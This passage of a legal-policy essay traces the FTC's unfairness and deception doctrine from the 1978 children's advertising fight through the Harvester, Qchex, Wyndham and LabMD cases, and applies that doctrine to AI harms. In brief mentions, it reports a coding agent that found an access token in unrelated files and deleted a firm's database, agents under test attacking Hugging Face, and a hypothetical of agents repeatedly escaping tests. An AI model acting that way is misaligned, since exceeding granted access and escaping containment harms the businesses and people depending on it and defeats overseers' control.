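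The industries raised $16 million to fight the proposed rule, equal to a quarter of the FTC's annual budget. Westen lists cereal, sugar, sweet and toy makers, broadcasters, wheat farmers and even cigarette companies, which feared they would be next. He thinks the FTC made a mistake by putting every remedy into one proposal, which gave its opponents a reason to unite. A district judge disqualified Pertschuk for bias because of a speech he gave on the subject. An appeals court reversed the ruling, but he withdrew anyway.

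### Congress retaliates

Congress had an opportunity to restrain the FTC when the agency's authorisation came up for renewal. Pertschuk says a committee or a chamber voted at some point to stop virtually every major FTC proceeding that had worried an industry. The agency also ran out of money and closed. Beales remembers the closure lasting several days, though lists of federal shutdowns usually record only 1 May 1980. President Carter confronted the negotiators at the White House, and on 28 May he reluctantly signed a compromise, the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980.

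The Act barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for any rule in the children's advertising proceeding or a substantially similar one. It also withheld funding for new unfairness rules on other advertising in fiscal years 1980 to 1982. Westen and MacLeod both describe a broader ban, but the text did not restrict the FTC's authority over deception or its individual unfairness cases. Congress also required advance notice of new rules to its own committees and more independent hearing officers. It let the two chambers together veto any FTC rule, a power the courts struck down within three years. *The FTC in the 1980's*, a contemporary analysis, reports that the funeral trade, insurers and bodies that set product standards also won limits on the agency.

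The Act with which Congress punished the FTC also created the civil investigative demand, the agency's main tool for investigating AI companies in 2026. The Act requires each demand to state what conduct is under investigation.

The children's advertising proceeding continued without its unfairness theory until the FTC closed it in the autumn of 1981. The staff had 60,000 pages of expert testimony and still believed that young children could not properly understand advertising, but they could not write a rule that fitted the problem. Only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, had an audience that was about half young children. A ban on advertising in the programmes young children liked best would have covered *I Love Lucy*. To reach the Saturday cartoons, the rule would have had to cover any programme where young children made up 19% of viewers, which would have removed advertising that mostly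 reached older people.

The sugar provisions fared no better. Staff had trouble defining a sweet, and dried fruit and potato crisps turned out to be among the foods worst for teeth. Staff also could not show that soft-drink advertisements changed what children believed about nutrition. Westen says the FTC stopped mainly for political reasons and partly because of these problems, whereas MacLeod and colleagues think the political pressure merely prompted an honest look at weak evidence. The two accounts are compatible. The difficulty over mixed audiences had already appeared in the 1978 report, but staff then expected to find a tolerable place to draw the line.

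### What each text narrowed

On 17 December 1980 all five commissioners, Pertschuk included, signed a letter to two senators that restated what "unfair" meant. They made consumer injury the main test and attached three conditions that Congress later wrote into the Act: the injury must be substantial, consumers must not reasonably be able to avoid it, and it must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the letter, trivial or speculative harm does not count, and emotional distress ordinarily does not. A small harm to many people can count, and so can "a significant risk of concrete harm".

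The commissioners dropped immoral or unscrupulous conduct as a separate ground and said that they had never relied on it alone. They treated public policy mainly as evidence about injury, but a policy that was clear, widely shared and written into statutes or court decisions could still settle a case by itself. Their example was a mail-order firm that sued its customers in courts too far away for them to reach. The FTC had condemned this practice by analogy with the constitutional right to due process. In a 1982 letter to Senators Packwood and Kasten, the FTC went further and, as Beales reads it, gave up public policy as an independent basis.

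Congress wrote most of this into law in 1994, when it reauthorised the agency for the first time in fourteen years. The provision, now section 45(n) of the U.S. Code (2018), bars the FTC from calling a practice unfair unless it meets the injury test. The FTC may consider established public policies as evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for its decision.

| Ground for calling a practice unfair | 1964 criteria | 1980 statement | 1994 statute |
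|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to consumers | One of three factors, with no duty to weigh benefits | The main test, with three conditions | Necessary in every case, with the same conditions |
| Public policy | Arguably enough alone | Usually evidence of injury, occasionally enough alone | Evidence only, never the primary basis |
| Immoral or unscrupulous conduct | Arguably enough alone | No longer a separate ground | Not mentioned |

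The law of deception narrowed differently. Until 1983 the FTC needed only to show that a claim had a "capacity to deceive". The textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* quotes one appeals court as saying that the Act protected "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". James Miller, the economist President Reagan chose to run the agency, wanted Congress to define deception more narrowly. MacLeod and colleagues recount some of the cases that had annoyed his staff. In one, the FTC objected to a "permanent" hair dye because it did not colour hair that had yet to grow. Congress did not act, so in October 1983 the FTC (1983) issued its own statement, over the dissents of Pertschuk and Patricia Bailey.

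The 1983 statement set out the present test, under which a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point. A baker can sell "Danish pastry" made in America even if a few people think it is imported. The FTC still did not have to prove that anyone had been misled. The statement also kept the principle that a claim aimed at a particular group should be judged by its effect on a reasonable member of that group, and it named children as an example. The idea behind the deception half of the 1978 proposal therefore survived.

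Congress has never put the 1983 definition of deception into Section 5. Courts have adopted it, but a later majority of commissioners can reinterpret it more easily than the 1994 unfairness test, which only Congress can change. Much of the argument over AI and deception is about how closely new proposals follow the 1983 statement. Sayyed (2026) uses both that statement and the 1980 letter to criticise the FTC's draft on AI accuracy.

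The narrower unfairness power was still effective. In 1984 the FTC held that International Harvester had acted unfairly by not warning farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. The risk was below one in 100,000, too low for a deception case, but the injuries were severe and a warning would have cost almost nothing. The same year, under Miller, the FTC finished the rule on credit contracts, which rested on an unfairness theory. In 1986 it won against Orkin, a pest-control firm that had raised its fees on 207,000 fixed-price contracts. Each customer lost only about $7 a year, but the company gained more than $7.5 million. Then the FTC largely stopped using the power. Beales complains that in the 1990s officials twisted deception theories to reach plainly unfair conduct, until they returned to unfairness late in the decade to deal with unauthorised charges on telephone bills.

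### Overreach or organised opposition

Beales concludes that officials will misuse a vague power when no principle constrains them, and that the FTC's unfairness power recovered once it had limits. The evidence of misuse includes Pertschuk's suggestions that the FTC might use unfairness against tax cheats, polluters and employers of illegal immigrants. One proposed rule would have restricted advertisements for non-prescription medicines to the exact words on government-approved labels, although the record contained no inquiry into whether other wording hurt anyone. Concern about this came before the industry campaign. *Regulating Unfair Practices Under the FTC Act* (Schwartz, 1977) called for a legal standard of unfairness the year before the children's proposal.

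Herrine thinks this gets both the law and the history wrong. He argues that the initiatives of the 1970s were popular and that Congress held repeated hearings to ask why the FTC was not moving faster. He attributes the backlash to organised businesses, which had already defeated a proposed consumer protection agency in 1978 and targeted the FTC next. On his account, the economists and lawyers who took over under Reagan reduced unfairness to its present form, rather than the 1980 letter. Their transition memo, drafted by Miller, called for defining the term solely by economic costs and benefits. He sees officials' beliefs as the main limit since then. His later article, *Unfairness, Reconstructed* (2025), describes a bipartisan group of officials who for four decades saw their job as promoting informed choice.

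Beales worked in Miller's FTC and Herrine wants the agency to use the power more, so neither is a detached observer. Pertschuk had the most to defend, but two of his points are easy to check. He says that critics at the 1979 Senate hearings did not fault any rule the FTC had put into effect, and that lobbyists attacked its efforts to remove regulation, such as restrictive professional codes, as fiercely as its new rules.

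The 1980 Act supports Herrine's account of why Congress curbed the FTC. If vagueness had been the main grievance, the obvious remedy would have been to define "unfair", which Congress did not do until 1994. The 1980 Act instead gave protection industry by industry, including to insurers and standards bodies whose quarrels with the FTC had little to do with the 1964 criteria. Beales better explains why the unfairness power lasted. Once the commission could say where its authority stopped, it was harder to ridicule, and Reagan's appointees were willing to use the test it offered. Herrine's claim that the limits on the power lie mostly in officials' minds fits the 1980 letter better than the 1994 statute, which rules out public policy as a primary basis for finding a practice unfair, regardless of who runs the agency.

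### How far the history carries over to AI

This history covers one agency and one major backlash, so it can't be used to estimate how often an ambitious use of Section 5 provokes retaliation. In 1978 every affected industry opposed the FTC, whereas some of the largest AI developers have asked for regulation, though not always for disinterested reasons. Power over the agency has also shifted from Congress toward the president. Pertschuk wrote that the FTC served two masters, the public interest and Congress, but that "the Congress held the whip". The current chairman says that the president alone decides what the agency does, so an AI company may get further by lobbying the White House than Congress.

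The FTC's recovery in the 1980s depended partly on decades of rulings, which its commissioners summarised in the 1980 and 1983 statements. No comparable record exists for AI so far. TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter from a technology policy group, counted thirteen consumer protection cases involving AI on the FTC's website and found none that appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. The FTC can say how it thinks settled principles apply to AI, but it cannot yet summarise a body of law on the subject.

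The retaliation fell mainly on industry-wide rules, which suggests that the FTC would face less political risk if it pursued AI companies one at a time. But the dangers that worry people most require precautions across the industry, and the FTC has been wary of subjects outside its expertise. The 1980 letter mentions a petition for a labelling rule on aerosol propellants, which the agency rejected because scientific and legislative bodies were already studying whether the chemicals were safe. A modern commission could give the same reason for declining to regulate models that might help someone make a pathogen.

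The FTC's difficulty in defining which foods to regulate may be the most useful warning, and a legislature would have had the same difficulty. The FTC wanted to regulate foods that rot teeth, so it focused on ingredients it could name, such as sugar and chocolate. The record then showed that some of the worst foods for teeth were not sweets. Legislators who use computing power as a proxy for the danger of an AI model face the same problem, and AI models change much faster than foods do.

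## What the legal test says when applied to AI harms

Under the 1994 test, whether a practice is unfair depends on the injury it causes, whether consumers can avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits. The cases behind this wording involved furnace salesmen, mail-order debts and repossessed cars, among other things. No court has ruled on how the test applies to a general-purpose AI model, so lawyers have to argue from cases about older products.

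### A rare hazard in a tractor

The FTC's ruling in *International Harvester Co* (1984) is probably the closest precedent for a hazard that is very unlikely but very bad. It concerned "fuel geysering" in petrol tractors with a fuel tank just above and behind the engine. In normal use the fuel could get hot enough to boil, and if the driver then loosened the cap, petrol might shoot out and catch fire. In one company test the jet rose twenty feet and the tank lost seven gallons.

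Harvester had made about 1.3 million of these tractors. The evidence covered more than 90 geysers, which burned eleven people and killed one. The company began receiving reports in 1955. In 1958 it described the problem to its dealers, who rarely passed such bulletins on. In 1963 it told buyers of new tractors not to open a hot tank, but it did not mention geysers. In 1980 it finally wrote to 630,000 customers to explain the danger and offer a free cap that prevented it, at a cost of about $2.8 million.

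The commissioners cleared Harvester of deception. They reasoned that selling a tractor implies only that it is reasonably safe to use, and they thought Harvester's tractors still were because the accident rate was so low. They found the company's silence unfair after comparing the injuries with the cost of a warning, but they refused to put an exact price on a burn or a death. They said consumers should get the benefit of the doubt in close cases about physical safety. The 1980 campaign cost about $233,000 for each known victim.

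This reasoning would apply well to an AI developer that knew of a rare, severe fault in its model and kept quiet. It would be less useful for making the developer fix the fault, because the FTC's staff challenged Harvester's failure to warn and expressly did not claim that the tank was in the wrong place. The remedy was also weak. The commissioners agreed that the company should have acted by 1963, but they issued no order because it had already warned its customers and stopped making petrol tractors.

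### How bad and how likely an injury must be

In 1985, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's rule on credit contracts and accepted the commission's view that a small harm to many people can be substantial. Much everyday AI harm is small for each person but spread across many people. If a chatbot wrongly costs ten million people $2 each, the total damage is $20 million, and the FTC need not show that any one of them lost much.

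Harm that is neither financial nor physical is harder to fit into the legal test. In its 1980 letter to Congress, the FTC said that emotional effects might count in an extreme case with clear, tangible injury, and compared them to the late-night calls that the law forbids debt collectors to make. A chatbot that encouraged a vulnerable user to stop taking medicine could probably meet that standard, but one that left millions of users slightly lonelier probably could not. In *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, Mufarrige (2025), who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that it was working on evidence of concrete financial injury but was open to a broader idea of harm in areas such as children's privacy and intimate images.

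The word "likely" is the difficult part of the test for advanced AI. In the Harvester case, the commissioners said the FTC could act on a likely injury but usually acted on harm that had already happened. They thought the accident rate was the best measure of risk for a product with a long record, and that for a product with no record the FTC would rely on "the most probative indirect evidence that is available". Commissioner Patricia Bailey, who dissented from the ruling on deception, preferred to look at how accidents came about. She reasoned that because the tanks heated up, farmers opened them, and the company knew both facts, the risk was present every time someone used the tractor.

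Bailey's approach suits AI better, because developers often learn from tests that a model can do something dangerous long before anyone is hurt. But a court would still have to decide whether a very small chance of a very large loss makes the loss "likely". In ordinary English it does not, but the FTC argued in a data-security case against the medical laboratory LabMD that it can, and the appeals court was sceptical.

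### Bystanders and other people's misuse

The 1994 wording protects "consumers", who need not be the company's customers. One example in the 1980 letter was a firm that gave away razor blades in a way that let small children get them. *Federal Trade Commission v. Neovi, Inc.* (McKeown, 2010), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, is the strongest authority on this point.

The case concerned Qchex, a website where a registered user could enter a bank account number and have the site print or email a cheque drawn on that account. Users did not have to prove the account was theirs. Over six years the company froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 cheques worth over $402 million, more than half the value of all cheques drawn through the site. Victims did not need any dealings with Qchex, and they included the University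 of Chicago, Goldman Sachs and the FTC itself. The court treated their losses as consumer injury without considering whether they were customers.

People who lose money to AI-assisted fraud therefore have a good precedent, and so, probably, do companies whose systems an AI agent damages. A death from a pathogen that someone designed with a model's help is a harder case. The FTC said in 1984 that the Act should stay focused on "the economic issues that are its proper concern", and a developer would argue that the victim was not injured as a consumer. The FTC could reply that it had counted burns and a death in that same case, and that Qchex's victims were not buying anything from Qchex either. The FTC's reading of the text seems better, but nobody has tested it.

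Qchex mainly argued that fraudsters had created the cheques, since the site could do nothing until a user typed in the details. McKeown answered that by this logic a publisher does not make books, because an author has to supply the words. Two parties can both be responsible for one violation. The FTC did not have to prove that Qchex knew about the harm, only that it was a predictable result of what the company did, and Qchex's president had testified that he expected fraud from the start. The company also could not excuse itself by saying that criminals who already had the victims' bank details would have robbed them some other way. AI developers often make a similar argument, that an attacker could have found the same help online. That argument is weak under this ruling once the FTC has shown that the model contributed to the injury. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wells*, the same court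 applied the ruling to a payment processor who ignored reversed charges at 10 to 20 times the permitted rate.

The judges said Qchex was liable for harm it had done "through its own deeds", by making and delivering cheques it had not verified, and not for helping criminals. They took no position on whether Section 5 covers aiding and abetting, and conceded that some congressional documents supported Qchex's view that it does not. The distinction is narrow, since the cheques hurt people only because fraudsters used them, but it could matter a good deal for AI. A hosted model that writes a malicious program on request produces the harmful item itself, much as Qchex printed the cheques. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download does not run it afterwards, whereas Qchex created and controlled the system that the fraudsters used.

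Critics of this kind of liability want to confine it to fairly obvious cases. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Dunstan, Szóka and Jung, 2025), by three lawyers at that policy group, sets out the argument that Ferguson made in the Rytr dissent. Ferguson was discussing a related theory, under which a company breaks the law by supplying someone else with the means of deception. On his account, the theory traditionally covers companies that sell a product that is inherently deceptive or has no purpose except to break the law, and companies that write false marketing that a retailer repeats. Melissa Holyoak, then also a commissioner, warned that a wider rule would make the developers of neutral tools answerable for whatever people did with them.

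In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) accepted Ferguson's exception for suppliers that know or have reason to know of a customer's plans, but objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

Qchex had honest users, so a rule limited to tools with no lawful purpose would not have covered it. It lost because it had reason to know about the fraud. It is unclear how much a company must know, and about whom. Qchex knew that a large share of its business was fraudulent, without necessarily knowing which user would steal next. In an earlier telemarketing case that the court discussed, banks had returned 40% of the withdrawals as unauthorised. Harmful requests may be a tiny fraction of what people ask a general-purpose model, yet the worst of them could do more damage than all the fraud on Qchex. The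 Harvester decision dealt with rare and severe harm that did not involve criminal misuse, while the criminal misuse of Qchex was constant, so neither decision settles how the test applies when misuse is rare and the harm is enormous.

A developer's own tests would be important evidence of whether it could have predicted a harm. If a developer had measured how well its model breaks into computer networks, it could hardly claim that a break-in was unpredictable. A developer that skipped the test could still be liable, because the FTC does not have to prove actual knowledge, but the agency would have less evidence to show a judge.

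### What consumers can reasonably avoid

Courts ask whether consumers had a free and informed choice to avoid the harm beforehand or limit it afterwards. Qchex argued that its victims could have got their money back from their banks. McKeown agreed with the trial judge that some victims never noticed the loss, and that the rest had to spend time, effort and money recovering it.

Bystanders to AI accidents have the easiest case, because they never chose the product and so could not have chosen a safer one. Users have a less certain case. In a sense they can avoid almost any injury by paying an expert to check the product, but the FTC recognised in 1980 that this may be too expensive to be practical. A person who asks a chatbot about a tax form could also ask an accountant, but would then have little reason to use the chatbot.

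Developers also tell users that their chatbots make mistakes, but Harvester's experience suggests that a general caution may not be enough. Its manuals told drivers not to open a hot tank, and most knew it was bad practice. The FTC still held that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, because they didn't understand what might happen if they ignored the advice. One farmer had been loosening the cap several times a day to stop it hissing. By the same reasoning, a line telling users to check important answers would not protect a developer that knew its model gave dangerous advice about a particular drug, though a specific, prominent warning might.

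Agents make it harder to decide whether users could reasonably have avoided the harm, because those users are often businesses that choose how much access to give them. A coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a car-rental software firm that had left a powerful access token in a file. The agent's maker could argue that any competent engineering team would have locked the token away, and PocketOS could reply that nobody would expect an agent to search unrelated files for a token and then use it. A court might well accept the maker's argument against a software company but reject it against a retired teacher who used the same agent to sort photographs.

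### Weighing a safeguard against a risk

In the Harvester case the commissioners compared the injuries with the cost of a warning. They did not weigh the value of tractors to farming, because they were judging the failure to warn, which had given the public no important benefit. The choice of practice matters at least as much for AI. If the FTC challenges a company for releasing a model without a particular safeguard, only the benefits that the safeguard would remove count. If it challenges the release itself, the company can count the model's whole value as a benefit. Mufarrige criticised the Rytr complaint for ignoring the "obvious countervailing benefits" of AI, a criticism that would have been harder to make against a narrower complaint.

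Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and a safeguard costing $4 million a year would remove the risk. The expected loss is $10 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs, so releasing the model without the safeguard is unfair if consumers could not have avoided the loss. If the chance were 0.02% instead, the expected loss would be $2 million a year and the same release would be lawful. The expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard when the chance is 0.04%, or one in 2,500 a year.

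A less effective safeguard, or one that also blocks some legitimate requests, moves the balance again:

| Yearly chance of a $10 billion loss | Expected loss | Safeguard removes the whole risk for $4 million | Safeguard removes half the risk for $4 million | Safeguard removes the whole risk for $4 million but costs users $5 million in blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | Unfair to omit it | Unfair to omit it | Unfair to omit it |
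| 0.05% | $5 million | Unfair to omit it | Lawful to omit it | Lawful to omit it |
| 0.02% | $2 million | Lawful to omit it | Lawful to omit it | Lawful to omit it |

Nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to say which row applies. Suppose officials watched ten similar models for five years without a disaster. They would see this clean record about 95% of the time if each model's true chance of disaster was 0.1% a year, and 99% of the time if it was 0.02%, so the record hardly helps them choose between the two. To rule out the higher figure from experience alone, with the usual 95% confidence, they would need about 3,000 disaster-free years of operation, counting each model's years separately. The models would change completely long before then, whereas the FTC had forty years of evidence about the tractors.

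That leaves test results, near misses and expert judgment, and experts who look at the same tests could easily disagree by a factor of five, the difference between 0.1% and 0.02%. The FTC has to prove its case, so this uncertainty usually helps the company. The commissioners' promise to give consumers the benefit of the doubt on safety would help the FTC, but it describes how they weigh evidence and does not bind a judge. The size of the loss is also a guess. And expected value treats a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion at once as no worse than a certain loss of $10 million a year. A legislature could decide to be more cautious than that about disasters, but a court might hesitate to do so under the present wording.

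The calculation is much more reliable when the precaution is cheap. If the safeguard cost $50,000 a year, omitting it would be unfair at any probability above one in 200,000, so the FTC could win without estimating the probability precisely. Section 5 therefore seems better suited to a developer that neglected something simple, such as revoking an old password, than to one that declined to spend a large part of its budget on a speculative defence.

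The FTC's account of costs may also favour developers. In 1980 it said it would count the wider burdens of a remedy on society, including paperwork and "reduced incentives to innovation and capital formation". Almost any restriction on AI arguably slows innovation somewhere. But the injury could slow it too, since a serious accident might put customers off the whole technology.

### The limited place of public policy

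Public policy can now support a finding of unfairness only if that finding rests on injury, and a single state's decision would not count as established policy under the 1980 letter.

There are few established policies on AI. California's SB 53 shows that one legislature worries about catastrophic risk. Laws against hacking and biological weapons are far better established, and the FTC could cite them to show that the outcomes they aim to prevent are injurious, but they do not indicate how much a developer should spend on prevention. Policy can also help defendants, since the FTC said that a statute affirmatively allowing a practice gives it reason to reconsider whether the practice does net harm. The president's plan to promote AI is not a statute or a court decision, so it would not count as established policy under the letter's terms. Mufarrige nevertheless linked the decision to set aside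 the Rytr order to that plan. The FTC does not need a legal justification for declining to bring a case.

State judges may have more freedom. UCL Practitioner's *New Ninth Circuit FTC Act opinion* (2010), a post on a blog about California's Unfair Competition Law, noted that some of the state's appeals courts seemed to be adopting the federal test of unfairness. Another had pointed out that the state law did not require judges to interpret it consistently with the federal one. In the Qchex case, the company asked the federal judges to take guidance from California decisions, but they refused, reasoning that following the laws of many states would produce inconsistent rulings.

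### Safety promises and silence

The test for deception avoids most of these difficulties, because the FTC does not have to prove injury or compare costs and benefits. The commissioners explained in the Harvester case that deception never has benefits worth weighing. The FTC must still show that a misleading claim was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

A developer might publish a promise not to release any model that could help an amateur make a pathogen until it has installed certain safeguards, then release one without them. The FTC can bring a deception case without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 0.02%, because the charge is that the company misled people about what it would do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and that implied ones are too if they concern a product's safety.

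The developer would still have defences. It may have promised only to aim for something, it may have made the promise sincerely and later changed its policy openly, or it may deny that the promise affected anyone's choice. In the 2025 speech, Mufarrige said that car buyers do not need to know how the suspension works, but that hiding a safety flaw harms them if knowing about it would have led them to buy a different car. In 2026 Mufarrige added that privacy is often a secondary characteristic of a product, so claims about it may be less likely to be material. A developer could say the same of its policy on pathogens, because people choose a chatbot for the quality of its answers and one customer's decision to go elsewhere would not noticeably change the risk of an epidemic. The FTC would have stronger evidence that the promise mattered if the customer were a hospital or bank that read the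 safety documents before signing a contract.

If the company says nothing, a deception case is much harder. The FTC distinguished three situations in 1984:

- **A half-truth is deceptive.** The makers of Geritol, a tonic, advertised that it relieved tiredness and left out the fact that most tiredness has causes it could not treat.
- **Silence is deceptive if it implies something false.** Buyers assume that any car can reach 55 miles an hour, so a manufacturer would have to tell them about one that could only do 35.
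- **A "pure omission" is not deceptive.** Here the seller has said nothing about a subject, and the circumstances give its silence no particular meaning.

The commissioners gave two reasons for excusing pure omissions. Buyers can be wrong about an infinite number of things, and a seller who tried to correct them all would fill every advertisement with disclaimers. Sellers also often leave things out without meaning to mislead anyone. The commissioners therefore wanted to weigh costs and benefits before requiring disclosure, which only the unfairness test allowed.

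Suppose two developers find in testing that their agents occasionally copy customers' passwords to other websites. One publishes a safety report that includes ten reassuring results but omits this finding, which looks like a deceptive half-truth. If the other publishes no report, the FTC would have to charge it with unfairness and argue about probabilities again, unless the fault is so common that the agent is unfit for ordinary use. A company can thus reduce its legal risk by telling the public less about safety. Laws such as SB 53, which require developers to publish safety information, remove much of this advantage.

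Bailey disagreed with the majority. She argued that buyers reasonably assume they can use a product safely unless told otherwise, so a seller who keeps quiet about a hidden hazard deceives them. The number of later accidents could not change what the seller had implied on the day of the sale. Her view would make it far easier to act against a secretive AI developer. The majority's worry about endless disclaimers applies to general-purpose models, which can go wrong in countless ways, but it has less force when the developer has found, studied and documented the fault, as Harvester had with fuel geysering, which its engineers called "a definite safety hazard" in a 1964 report.

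### Harms that the words reach poorly

Some of the harms that people fear most from AI do not injure anyone as a consumer. Large numbers of fabricated political videos may leave voters less able to tell what is true, but those voters have not made a bad purchase. Someone who loses a job to an AI system is injured as a worker, and the lower prices that follow would count as a benefit to consumers. Even the rule about small harm to many people requires a concrete loss that can be added up, and a general decline in trust does not provide one.

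The word "likely" in the test covers a risk that has not yet hurt anyone, but such a risk is hard to prove. Mufarrige said that the FTC should use Section 5 only where a practice undermines consumer choice or where empirical evidence can satisfy the balancing test. For an unprecedented disaster, direct evidence of that kind would come too late. A model used only inside the company that developed it poses another problem. It has no customers, so the FTC would have to build its case entirely on harm to outsiders. Such a model can harm outsiders, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested and were not on sale.

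Government and military use of AI is largely beyond the FTC's reach, because its power covers people and businesses, not the armed forces or other federal departments. A company that sells models to the military remains subject to Section 5, but its customer is the government, and civilians killed abroad by an AI-guided weapon are not consumers in any ordinary sense. A contractor that followed official specifications might also claim some of the government's legal protection.

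Other limits depend on who is acting. A bank that lets an AI agent handle customers' money answers mainly to banking regulators. In its 1980 letter, the FTC suggested that it might not act on health and safety matters where another agency had primary responsibility, which could include many medical uses of AI. Section 5 covers foreign companies whose conduct foreseeably injures people in the United States, but an order has little effect on a developer with no American staff, assets or customers. Because genuine non-profits are exempt, a university laboratory could give away a dangerous model without satisfying the unfairness test, while a company selling the same model would have to justify any precautions it left out.

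## What court decisions show: the data-security cases

Data security is the closest thing to a completed test of whether a broadly worded law can govern a fast-changing technical risk. Hackers kept finding new ways to break in, people whose data leaked usually had no say in how companies stored it, and Congress never passed a general data-security law. According to its *2023 Privacy and Data Security Update* (2024), the FTC has instead relied on Section 5 and some narrower statutes, bringing one case at a time.

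The *Commission Statement Marking the FTC's 50th Data Security Settlement* (2014) covers settlements reached since 2002. According to a later FTC release (2024), the number of data-security cases had reached 89 by the end of 2023. That is about four a year, though millions of businesses hold customers' data. Nearly all the cases ended in consent orders. Only two companies, the hotel group Wyndham and a small medical laboratory called LabMD, litigated until a federal appeals court ruled on the FTC's power. Wyndham failed to establish that the FTC couldn't sue it, while LabMD successfully challenged what the FTC could order.

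### From broken promises to weak security

In the late 1990s the FTC encouraged companies to write their own privacy policies and treated violations of those policies as deception. This approach did not cover companies that made no promises. In 2000 the FTC told Congress that it could not make companies adopt fair information policies, which would have let customers see and correct the data held about them.

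From 2005 the FTC also charged companies with unfairness for weak security, regardless of what they had promised. In its account of the litigation, the digital rights group CDT (2017) cites an early order against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club. The FTC asked whether a company's precautions were reasonable given the amount and sensitivity of the data it held, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of better tools. According to the law review comment *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, the controversial cases have mostly been these unfairness cases.

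### Wyndham and fair notice

Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel's computer system stored guests' card details, was set up to Wyndham's specifications, and was linked to the company's network. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) describes three attacks, based on allegations that the judges had to accept as true at that stage.

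| Attack | How the hackers got in | Accounts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | Through one hotel's network, then by guessing logins until they reached an administrator account | More than 500,000 |
| March 2009 | Through an administrator account | About 50,000, from 39 hotels |
| Late 2009 | Through an administrator account | About 69,000, from 28 hotels |

Fraudulent charges came to at least $10.6 million. The alleged security failures were basic. Hotels kept card numbers in plain text, and one used "micros", after the company that made the software, as both the username and password for remote access. Wyndham let a hotel connect to its network with an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update. It learned of the third attack when a credit card company passed on cardholders' complaints. In its privacy policy, Wyndham told customers that it used encryption,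 firewalls and "industry standard practices".

The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012 for deception and unfairness, but the appeal concerned only unfairness. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business itself. Judge Thomas Ambro and two colleagues found no legal authority for this argument. Like the judges in the Qchex case, they held that a company can be liable for a foreseeable crime that it made easier. Wyndham did not claim that the attacks were unforeseeable.

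Wyndham also pointed to three newer laws that told the FTC to protect data on children's websites, at financial institutions and in credit reports. It argued that Congress would not have needed them if Section 5 already covered data security. Tobacco companies had defeated the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with a similar argument in 2000. But the FDA had spent decades denying that it had power over tobacco, and using that power would have meant banning a product that Congress had chosen to regulate. The privacy laws did not conflict with Section 5. They required the FTC to write rules that would otherwise have been optional, and some made the rules easier to write.

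By the same reasoning, a narrow federal AI law would supplement Section 5 unless Congress provided otherwise. Ferguson's statement that the FTC should not be the general AI regulator would not help a developer much either, because it concerns what the agency should do and does not deny that it has the power.

The argument most relevant to AI was about fair notice, the constitutional principle that the government cannot punish people under a law too vague for an ordinary person to understand. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which precautions to take, though it did not seriously dispute that poor security could be unfair in general.

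How much notice the Constitution requires depends on the kind of law. A civil law that regulates business fails only if it is so vague that it amounts to no standard. Courts had required more notice, called "ascertainable certainty", when they deferred to an agency's interpretation, because an agency may read a statute more strictly than a judge would and may change its reading after an election. Wyndham wanted this higher level of notice, but it had also repeatedly insisted that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. The judges reasoned that if a court was going to interpret the statute itself, Wyndham needed fair notice only of what the statute meant. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so courts will probably apply the lower notice requirement to AI companies as well.

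The judges had "little trouble" finding that Wyndham had enough notice. Under the 1994 wording, a company must compare the likely harm with the cost of better security, and it has no right to a law precise enough to remove every close call. Wyndham's case was not close, because the FTC alleged that it had no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one. After the second attack, at the latest, Wyndham should have realised that a court might find its precautions inadequate. An FTC guidebook from 2007 had recommended firewalls, strong passwords and regular updates. The FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions, which processed card payments, listed five failings, each closely matching one alleged against Wyndham.

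After the ruling, Wyndham pointed out in a statement quoted in NextTV's *Court Upholds FTC Authority Over Hack* that the court had taken the FTC's allegations at face value. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no judge ever decided whether its security was unfair. The ruling is therefore strongest against gross neglect. A developer that skipped a new and unproven safeguard could claim far more convincingly than a hotel chain without firewalls that it did not know the law required one. That claim would be much harder to make if the developer's agents had escaped from one test and then escaped again.

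### LabMD and the unenforceable order

LabMD tested samples for cancer and had about thirty employees. In 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's work computer, against company policy. The manager had set it to share a folder of documents. For some months in 2007 and 2008, that folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. At least two million people were using the network LimeWire ran on at any given time.

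A security firm called Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. It falsely claimed that other people were searching for the file and downloading it. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed it because the agency's staff had not shown that anyone had suffered substantial injury or was likely to. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision. They held that the disclosure of medical information was itself an injury and that leaving LabMD's file of patient data on LimeWire was likely to cause more. They ordered LabMD, which had stopped operating, to maintain for twenty years a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

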